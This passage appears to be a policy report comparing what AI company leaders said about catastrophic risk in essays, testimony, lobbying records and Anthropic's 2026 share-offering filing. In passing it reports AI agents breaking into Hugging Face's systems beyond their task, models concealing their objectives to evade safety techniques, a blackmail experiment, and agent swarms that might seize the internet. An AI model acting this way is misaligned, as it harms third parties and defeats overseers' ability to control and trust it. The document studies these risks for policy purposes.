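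These figures measure lobbying activity and give almost no information about what the lobbyists wanted. On the form, a lobbyist picks a broad issue area from a fixed list and describes the specific topic in a free-text box. The law doesn't require the lobbyist to say whether the client supports or opposes a bill, or what changes it has asked for. Larkfield could enter "licensing of AI models" whether it was trying to pass a licensing bill or block it. Readers have to find the US Chamber of Commerce's position elsewhere, such as in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which called SB 1047's requirements "premature". The federal forms would not have shown even the topic in that case, because they don't cover lobbying of state governments.

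Campaign spending shows more about which side funders take, since political committees back or attack particular candidates. Leading the Future, a network Greg Brockman and his wife have funded, opposes strict state rules. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars of company money into its own super PACs. Anthropic, Amodei and some OpenAI employees have funded groups on the other side.

Political donations can also be in tension with a company's written positions. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target in the 2026 elections. OpenAI had welcomed the act, but its president, Greg Brockman, was among the network's largest donors. His donation was personal, so it does not make OpenAI's own statements contradictory. But a New York legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next AI bill would probably pay more attention to the campaign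 against Bores than to OpenAI's praise for his law.

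## Essays, policy papers and interviews on catastrophic risk

Lobbying forms and donations show whom a company supports but rarely why. Company leaders give their reasons at length in essays, policy papers and interviews. In an essay, the writer chooses the subject, length and timing and doesn't have to turn to a senator's question about another topic, such as deepfakes, so if a danger is missing, the writer left it out.

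Ten texts contain most of what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have published on catastrophic risk in essays, policy papers and open statements since 2023. The first was OpenAI's May 2023 paper on governing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Two more OpenAI papers followed in 2026: *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* and *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman wrote two essays on his own blog between the 2023 and 2026 papers. Amodei wrote four on his, including *Policy on the AI Exponential* and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

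| Date | Text | Harm named | Probability or date | Request to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI, *Governance of superintelligence* | Existential risk | AI above expert level in most fields conceivable within ten years | An international body to inspect and audit the largest projects |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Human extinction | None | Make the risk a global priority |
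| Sept 2024 | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | Upheaval in jobs, wars over scarce AI | Superintelligence perhaps a few thousand days away | No safety rule |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Mostly about benefits | Powerful AI possibly by 2026 | Keep democracies ahead, partly by controlling chips |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | AI with the wrong goals, power in too few hands | AI that makes discoveries likely in 2026 | No safety rule |
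| Jan 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Loss of control, biological attack, dictatorship, mass job loss | Powerful AI possibly in one to two years | Transparency laws, chip export controls |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* | Economic upheaval | Superintelligence on its way | Rethink taxes and the working day |
| Mid-2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Powerful AI likely in a year or two if trends hold | Compulsory outside tests, power to block a release |
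| Sept 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | AI able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | Require outside evaluators, support a coordinated slowdown |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future* | Loss of human control | Limits tied to capability, not dates | Aimed mainly at other laboratories |

The extinction statement commits its signers to very little. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes its single sentence, which ranks the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Someone could sign it whether they put the odds of extinction at 1% or 50%, and even if they opposed every AI bill in Congress. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it, but Musk and Zuckerberg did not.

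### Altman's requests faded and came back

Six days after Altman first testified to the Senate, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Much of it matches his testimony, including the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But it also suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. Altman had not mentioned this idea when Kennedy asked him for two or three reforms. He was not necessarily hiding it, since Kennedy wanted so few, but it would have interested the committee at least as much as licensing did.

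The paper also supports Leach's view that Altman treated AI as inevitable in his testimony. That view was hard to check because Altman never told the senators that AI was inevitable. He and his co-authors came close to saying so in the paper, where they thought that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because it lay on the path technology was already taking.

Between 2023 and late 2026, Altman's essays had much less about catastrophe. He thought superintelligence was near and mentioned the need to make AI pursue what people really want, but he asked for no licences, compulsory tests or audits. His prepared statement to the Senate in May 2025 had the same emphasis, so he was not using his blog to raise alarms that he kept from senators. *The Intelligence Age* also came out before the 2024 election, which counts a little against the theory that he dropped licensing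 to please a Republican majority. (Only a little, because he didn't argue against licensing there either.)

When asked at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, two months after that hearing, he still described catastrophic risks from AI. He listed three fears: that an enemy would get superintelligence first, that people would lose control of a system that resisted them, and that AI would gradually take over because everyone had come to rely on it.

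OpenAI's April 2026 paper is mostly about economics. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI wanted to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday, and that critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026) complained in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI was once again presenting itself as humanity's responsible steward. The critics had some reason to be suspicious, since OpenAI also backed the Illinois liability shield that year. But proposals about taxes don't contradict a warning about extinction, and OpenAI didn't play down the scale of the change when it wrote that "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

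By November 2026, Altman's main subject was loss of control. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that he and Brockman agreed handing it over would be a "terrible idea". Twelve days later, he and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) quotes them as writing that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

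This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 paper, which was about whether the world could stop superintelligence, not what OpenAI would choose. The larger difference is in enforcement. The newer proposal has a bolder goal, but Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In 2023 they had at least said who would check, proposing an international authority that could inspect and audit.

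### Amodei asked for what he thought he could get

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended *The Adolescence of Technology* more for its remedies than its warnings. Within months, Amodei called for much stronger remedies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that regulators treat AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks.

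He also explained why Anthropic had asked for less until then. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the risks would take, so Anthropic decided that "the right approach at that time was transparency". This fairly describes the company's position in 2024 and 2025, but it omits that Amodei told senators in July 2023 that models should have to pass safety tests before release.

Amodei added that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". So when Clark asked a House committee in June 2025 for testing capacity and export controls, he was probably asking for what Anthropic thought it could get, not everything it believed the country needed. Advocates often do this, but legislators who hear a modest request tend to assume that granting it would solve the problem. Researchers coding testimony should therefore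 not treat a request as the company's view of what would be sufficient unless the witness says so.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The timeframe makes this warning more specific than most about AI, but like his 2023 forecast about biological weapons, it concerns only what AI could do.

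His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest to reach, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI the hardest.

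Amodei wrote that calls for a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. That is a reasonable reason to change his mind, and he could hardly have given it in 2023. Musk signed the best-known of those calls in March 2023, within weeks of incorporating xAI.

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk and Altman both backed the essay within hours. Altman endorsed less than the headlines suggested. In his post, reproduced in Wheatley (2026), *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, but he did not mention limits on speed or talks with authoritarian governments. The phrase can also be interpreted in different ways. For Amodei, pacing means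 taking enough time to make each model safe and doesn't mean halting progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a set capability level are developed at all.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March, replied that the companies could slow down without waiting for a law. He told them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting a waiver from antitrust law to "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

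People who take the danger much more seriously have asked the same question. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (April 2026) observed that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a huge risk, and asked what stops them from agreeing to do something about it.

Sacks was right that a company can act alone. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But one company's caution doesn't restrain a rival that disagrees. An agreement among competitors to hold back products is also the sort of deal antitrust law exists to police, so Sacks can't easily tell companies both to agree and to stop worrying about antitrust. His reply works best against a leader who insists on a new law before taking any precautions, which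 neither Altman nor Amodei did.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Hassabis supported the September call more cautiously than Altman and Musk did. Hassabis was already giving public warnings in October 2023, when he told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and proposed starting with an international scientific panel like the IPCC. Google's letters to California lawmakers in 2024 were mostly about competitiveness. His statements and the letters don't conflict, because he wanted international oversight and Google was opposing a state law, but a legislator would form a different idea of the company's concerns from each.

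Meta has been the most consistent of the large developers, and has warned the least. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who promote AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", but in 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that when his rivals called for a coordinated slowdown, he wrote that each laboratory had the responsibility and the incentive to set its own pace. He repeated his opposition later that month, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

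Zuckerberg argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so the market already rewards safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, adds that Zuckerberg offered Meta's agent, Muse, as proof, because the company had delayed its release over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. The argument is fairly good for dangers that customers notice, but weaker for a model that obediently helps its user make a weapon, since the people harmed aren't the customers. Market pressure also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

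### The estimate the Senate did not hear

In October 2023, about ten weeks after his Senate testimony, Amodei said on the Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, that he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%. He said he had often given this figure, so he probably had it in mind when he testified, but he did not give it to the senators.

Amodei's number referred to a disaster on the scale of human civilization, which is not the same as extinction. It combined several causes: failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or governments, conflict that AI provokes, and society's inability to cope. He gave no date or death toll. Two people could both say 15% with one thinking mostly of AI that escapes human control and the other mostly of terrorists. The first would want limits on what companies build, while the second might be satisfied with limits on who can use AI.

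He left out the size of the risk. But he did warn the senators about the dangers, and their first questions didn't call for an overall estimate, so his answers pass the test for omissions. His prepared statement is the better place to look for an omission.

There is a good case that he owed the Senate the figure. A senator who hears that AI "might" threaten humanity could imagine odds of one in a thousand or one in four, which would justify very different laws. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants work with probabilities far smaller than 10%. It is also odd that podcast listeners know more than legislators about how worried a witness is.

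The argument against including the 10% to 25% figure is that it was a guess. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and Amodei could describe what it found, but no comparable research supported the figure. If he had given both in one statement, the research would have made the guess seem better supported than it was, and the guess would probably have been the only thing anyone reported.

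A chief executive who repeatedly gives the same estimate of a danger, and then testifies about how to regulate that danger, should include the estimate in the prepared statement and say how little evidence supports it. Requiring witnesses to volunteer every guess they have made in an interview seems too strict. Senators could also ask for an estimate in a question for the record that specifies the event, the period, and whether the estimate assumes that Congress does nothing.

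Other leaders' figures are also hard to compare. Musk said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a similar question in 2011 with "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about what he called Anthropic's "alarmist approach". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", alongside an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The estimates are of different events, but Moreno took them together as evidence that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc". The letter may make future witnesses more cautious about giving such estimates.

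### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics, including the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and large companies can afford strict rules more easily than small ones. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as "a positioning statement". Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares. The argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company in the lead has an interest in how its competitors' pace is set.

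Amodei gave this argument some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing need not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". But his commitment to outside evaluators didn't depend on anyone else's agreement.

Moreno's letter fits the marketing theory badly. He could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He saw a conflict that would not exist if warnings helped sell shares. Much of the industry seems to agree with Moreno that warnings are bad for business. Amodei wrote that people in AI circles had begun saying the technology needed "better marketing". He disagreed because he thought the public was right to be worried. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had said he usually avoided dwelling on AI's benefits, partly because executives who do so can sound like propagandists.

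Still, a warning that hurts the industry can help one company. A bank that is nervous about AI may buy from whichever developer seems most careful. Amodei says Anthropic wants companies to compete on safety, so its warnings are supposed to be compatible with its sales. That gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate the risks, but doesn't show that it has.

### Or do leaders play the dangers down?

Other critics think the warnings are too mild. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using the word as a slur and trying to look like the sensible middle. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone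 builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In their view, even 25% is far too low.

Such a disagreement doesn't show that Amodei is hiding anything, since he may just think they are wrong. Showing that a leader plays down a danger requires an example of the same speaker, or at least the same company, describing it as worse elsewhere. Clark came close to providing one when he called the blackmail experiment emblematic of AI's risks and later told Dunn not to worry about it. Altman's remarks at the Federal Reserve are another possible example, since none of the three fears he listed there was in his prepared statement to the Senate two months earlier. Neither case is conclusive, because the subject and the questions differed between the two occasions.

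Both charges can also be true at once. A company might exaggerate how powerful its next model will be and understate how poorly it can control the current one.

### Evidence that would help

Altman, Musk and Amodei were concerned about AI's dangers before they had anything to sell, so they did not invent the danger to promote a product. Altman's 2015 blog post on superhuman machine intelligence predates OpenAI, and in a second post he called for governments to regulate the technology. Goertzel recalls that Musk became alarmed in 2014, long before xAI existed. In 2016, Amodei co-wrote a technical paper on accidents in AI systems, five years before he and others founded Anthropic.

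But a sincere warning can also be a reason to put the speaker in charge. Goertzel adds that Musk followed his alarm by trying to build the technology himself and control as much of it as he could. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. OpenAI was founded that December, so even Altman's earliest warnings came only a few months before he had a laboratory to promote.

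Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative, provided that outsiders can measure what it gave up. OpenAI's pause in training would count, as would its decision to put off its share offering this year, which the company linked to its safety work. Both could also have had ordinary commercial reasons. A warning is better evidence when it comes with support for a binding rule, particularly if the rule would delay the speaker's own next model more than a rival's.

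Researchers could also compare what a company tells different audiences within the same few months. If the warnings are marketing, they should be most prominent in sales material and in interviews aimed at customers. If the company plays the danger down, its warnings should be weakest before regulators and investors, who can act on them. The ExxonMobil study was persuasive because it also had internal documents. Lawsuits have made public only a few such records about AI companies, including Altman's email to Musk.

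## Risk disclosures to investors

An AI company that needs investors' money has an obvious reason to play down the dangers of AI to them. But before it can sell shares to the American public, it has to give them a prospectus describing the business and its risks. The prospectus is the main part of a registration statement, or Form S-1, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, six weeks after Amodei called for AI development to slow down.

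### Liability for misleading investors

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, the officers who signed the statement, and the banks that underwrote the offering, but these defendants can avoid liability by showing that they checked the text with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

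Many people therefore have reason to read every sentence before it is published. The cover of Anthropic's filing lists fourteen people to receive copies, ten of them at two outside law firms. SEC staff also review drafts but don't vouch for the result. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

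The same law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that omitting a danger will lead to $1 billion in damages. Omitting it then costs $1 million on average, while adding a paragraph costs almost nothing. Warnings also protect the optimistic parts of the document, because courts tend to dismiss complaints about a forecast that came with specific warnings. SEC rules discourage risk factors that could apply to any company, but companies seldom suffer for including too many.

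A company can be sued for warning that something might happen when it already has. A federal appeals court let investors pursue claims of this kind against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2023. In both cases, investors said the company had warned that it might fail to protect users' data when it knew it had already failed to. The court did not find that either company had misled anyone, but the rulings give lawyers a good reason to say that something has happened, if it has, rather than that it could. A company's statements of present fact are therefore better evidence of what it believes than its list of things that might happen.

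### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that risk factors make up roughly 30% of the filing. They are about four and a half times as long as Meta's, by Mills's count. The length is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is, because the section also covers ordinary matters such as competition and regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, considers sprawling lists of risks common.

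The warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" applies particularly to AI that people misuse, weaponize or allow to act with high autonomy. Nolan reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". This wording is mild compared with the estimate of the company's chief executive, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

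Anthropic is more specific about alignment, meaning whether its models pursue the goals their developers intend. It states as present facts that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also says models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. It warns that misaligned models inside the company could therefore undermine the safety research or introduce flaws into the training of later models, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that flaws could build up over successive versions of Claude "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".

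In June 2025, Clark told Dunn that he shouldn't be worried about the blackmail experiment because companies do this kind of research and publish it. Anthropic has now told investors that its models do part of that research and may become harder to check. The two statements were made sixteen months apart, and the models changed a great deal in between, so this isn't an inconsistency between venues. But a member of Congress who remembers only Clark's answer has an outdated picture of how well the company can test its models.

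The filing also covers the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it made a stronger statement in the first amendment, *S-1/A-1*. Rijo reports that the amendment cites internal estimates and expectations for future models, which "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reaching that threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", would trigger extra safety rules.

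The amendment mainly added third-quarter financial results, which Nolan (2026) also covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, but someone evidently decided to update the section on acceleration too. Despite the word "may", the new sentence is unusually good evidence of what the company thinks, because it describes internal estimates and would be a false statement of fact if none existed.

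### The cost of speaking about danger

Anthropic tells investors that its position on safety could hurt its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

This risk has already materialized. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and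 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its filing of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". With these two warnings, Anthropic in effect admits that it has a financial motive to say less about danger in public, including to Congress. The warnings don't show that it has acted on that motive, and Amodei published his September essay while the dispute with the Pentagon was in the courts. But now that Anthropic has public shareholders, some may ask why its executives volunteer statements that its lawyers consider a liability.

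### Three claims compared with Amodei's essay

Anthropic had settled on the filing's phrase "existential risks" within 17 days of the essay. Reuters reported the phrase on September 29, in a story that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted the same day. It would be hard to attribute a difference between the essay and the filing to changed circumstances.

| Subject | Filing | Amodei's essay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
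| Loss of control | Autonomous AI could do harm "at scale without human intervention" | Faulty agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months | Different emphasis |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Central to the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading | Under way since about the summer, and a reason to slow down | Agreement on the facts, tension over the response |
| Slowing down | Outside evaluators now, other steps only with the rest of the industry | Outside evaluators now, limits on speed by agreement | Agreement |

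On loss of control, both texts describe AI systems acting harmfully without anyone's instruction. But Amodei gave a timeframe and a damage estimate, and the warning in the filing has neither. A reasonable investor would probably want to know both. The lawyers had a reason to omit them, because a 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies but not forecasts in an initial public offering, which made a dated prediction risky to include. Amodei was also writing about the whole industry, and the incident that alarmed him involved OpenAI's agents, not Anthropic's.

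The second comparison comes closest to a conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei had just cited the same process as a reason for everyone to slow down. In June, four days after Anthropic submitted its confidential draft, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging a global pause on development.

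Someone could hold both positions, just as a country can build missiles and sincerely want a treaty that limits everyone's missiles, because disarming alone would leave it worse off. Still, an investor who read only the filing would think of self-improving AI mainly as something Anthropic must achieve, while a reader of the essay would think of it mainly as something to restrain. The positions would become incompatible if Anthropic turned down an enforceable speed limit on self-improving AI to protect its business.

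The third pair is consistent. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus separates what Anthropic will do alone from what needs the rest of the industry, as Amodei did. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses similar reasoning. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The third version replaced that approach because the overall risk depends on several developers. So if Anthropic retreated from a promise to act alone, it did so in that policy, and the prospectus only repeats the later position.

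The filing also shows that slowing down alone would be expensive for Anthropic. Rijo reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company that owes that much needs its revenue to keep growing. This makes a unilateral slowdown much less likely, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's support for an industry-wide one is insincere.

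### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that it treats most alignment problems as prosaic. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also thinks Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

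The legal setting explains some of this. Most prospectuses describe risks in impersonal sentences about what could happen, and a company that wrote in the more personal style of an essay would give its opponents in court more statements to use against it. It also makes sense for a company to be cautious about describing the financial cost of safety. If Anthropic told investors that it would give up a large share of its profits for safety, they could reasonably hold it to that statement or refuse to invest. Mowshowitz himself describes most of the content of such filings as repetitious boilerplate.

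But the setting doesn't explain why existential risk gets so little space in a section of nearly 70,000 words. Anthropic had room to explain how a catastrophe might happen and how likely its leaders think it is, as Amodei has done elsewhere. Its lawyers might reply that investors need to know about losses they could suffer, and that extinction would make those losses irrelevant. Before the filing came out, The State of AI, an online publication, argued that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, and predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger to humanity as regulatory, reputational and legal risks to the business.

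That prediction was partly right. Anthropic named the risk to humanity directly, but the passage Carpenter quotes about flaws spreading between models goes on to warn that Anthropic's ability to deploy its most advanced models could suffer. Chakravorti complains more broadly that the filing counts harms to other people only where they might become costs to the company. He finds one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills because of it. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. Chakravorti created a register of such harms and recommends it as a source, so he isn't a neutral judge of what is missing, but he describes the purpose of a prospectus accurately.

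Anthropic's share offering provides some evidence against the theory that the company's warnings are marketing, at least as it applies to investors. Anthropic emphasizes the benefits of AI in its sales material and concentrates its warnings in the filing, where the law requires them. The offering's website leads with a quotation from the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, on the condition that people manage AI well. Of the eleven chapters in the accompanying video for investors, one has "safety" in its title and three are named after other companies, including the insurer AIG. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

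Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. On November 17 Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The registration took effect the next day, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any share offering before it. Axios had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but demand from other investors outweighed any such discount.

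The result suggests that buyers didn't see the conflict Moreno saw between warning of extinction and selling shares. They may still have thought the danger was serious. Someone who expects AI either to make Anthropic very rich or to kill everyone has a reason to buy, since cash would be no use in the second case. Many buyers may also have skipped the risk factors and looked at revenue, which had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

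### OpenAI, SpaceX and the older companies

OpenAI's draft registration statement remains confidential. In June, Axios expected it to be public by the time Anthropic priced its offering, so that investors could compare the two, but OpenAI then postponed its own offering. The statement's risk factors will be worth reading closely because Altman's essays and testimony in 2024 and 2025 contained fewer warnings than Amodei's. Strong language about loss of control would suggest that disclosure law had led OpenAI to state a risk Altman had chosen not to stress, or only that its lawyers were influenced by Anthropic's filing.

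SpaceX's prospectus covers xAI, which was already part of the company when it raised $75 billion in June. It is hard to compare with Anthropic's because SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, so a shorter discussion of AI risk would be natural. Musk didn't endorse Amodei's call to slow down until September, so that endorsement can't be used to show that investors were misled in June. His 2024 estimate of the odds that AI would end humanity is a fairer test, because he made it well before the offering and an investor in a company that builds advanced AI might reasonably want to know its founder's estimate.

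Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing about dangerous AI capabilities in the parts they sampled of Microsoft's, Alphabet's and Meta's annual reports for 2024. This is consistent with what Zuckerberg says elsewhere, but harder to reconcile with what leaders at the other two companies have said. Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer had both signed the extinction statement, and Brad Smith raised catastrophic misuse unprompted when he testified in 2025.

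These look like omissions, but the case is not strong. The researchers labelled an average of only about nine sentences per company, too few to support a firm conclusion about any one of them. Microsoft and Alphabet could also argue that AI catastrophe was not yet material to businesses that earned most of their money from other things. That argument is getting weaker as AI takes up more of their spending, and Anthropic's filing weakens it further because lawyers for Microsoft and Alphabet can no longer say that nobody puts this kind of risk in a securities document.

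### What boilerplate reveals about belief

A general warning is weak evidence that a company's leaders believe it, because a careful lawyer would include it whether or not they did. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Larkfield's leaders take extinction seriously, and that their lawyers would include a general warning 95% of the time if they do and 80% of the time if they don't. Finding the warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 54%.

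Now suppose Larkfield admits that its own safety tests are becoming less reliable. Perhaps 60% of companies with worried leaders would write that, and 15% of the others. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Larkfield's leaders were worried should now think there is an 80% chance. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the passage on measuring alignment deserves more attention than the more famous phrase about humanity. The passage is specific to Anthropic, starts from facts that someone could check, and is embarrassing for a company that promotes itself as safe.

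Neither kind of sentence shows how likely the leaders think a catastrophe is. Lawyers use "could" for both a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-four event, so a researcher who compared "could pose existential risks" with Amodei's numerical estimate would find no contradiction and learn almost nothing. For the same reason, the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic privately expects disaster or that it has told investors everything its leaders believe.

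Changes in the text are more informative, because lawyers tend to leave a risk factor alone until something makes them revise it. The new sentence on accelerating progress appeared within a week of the first public version. As a listed company, Anthropic will now have to file annual reports with updated risk factors and quarterly reports noting any material changes. Legislators can ask the company's next witness about each revision, starting with whether Anthropic has since reached the threshold it told investors it might reach "imminently".

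## Claims of safety readiness checked against conduct

Anthropic's warning that it might "imminently" reach a threshold matters because the company has promised to apply extra safety rules when it does. Many claims of safety readiness depend on promises like this one, which outsiders can compare with what companies later did.

### Making a claim checkable

To check a readiness claim, an outsider needs to know what the company promised to do, by when, and what public record the act should leave. If Larkfield says only that it takes testing seriously, nothing it does later could prove it wrong. Suppose it instead commits to publishing the results of its dangerous-capability tests for every new model, but gives no date. Release day is a fair deadline, because customers and officials need the results once the model is in use. The public record should be a dated document that names each test and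 gives its result.

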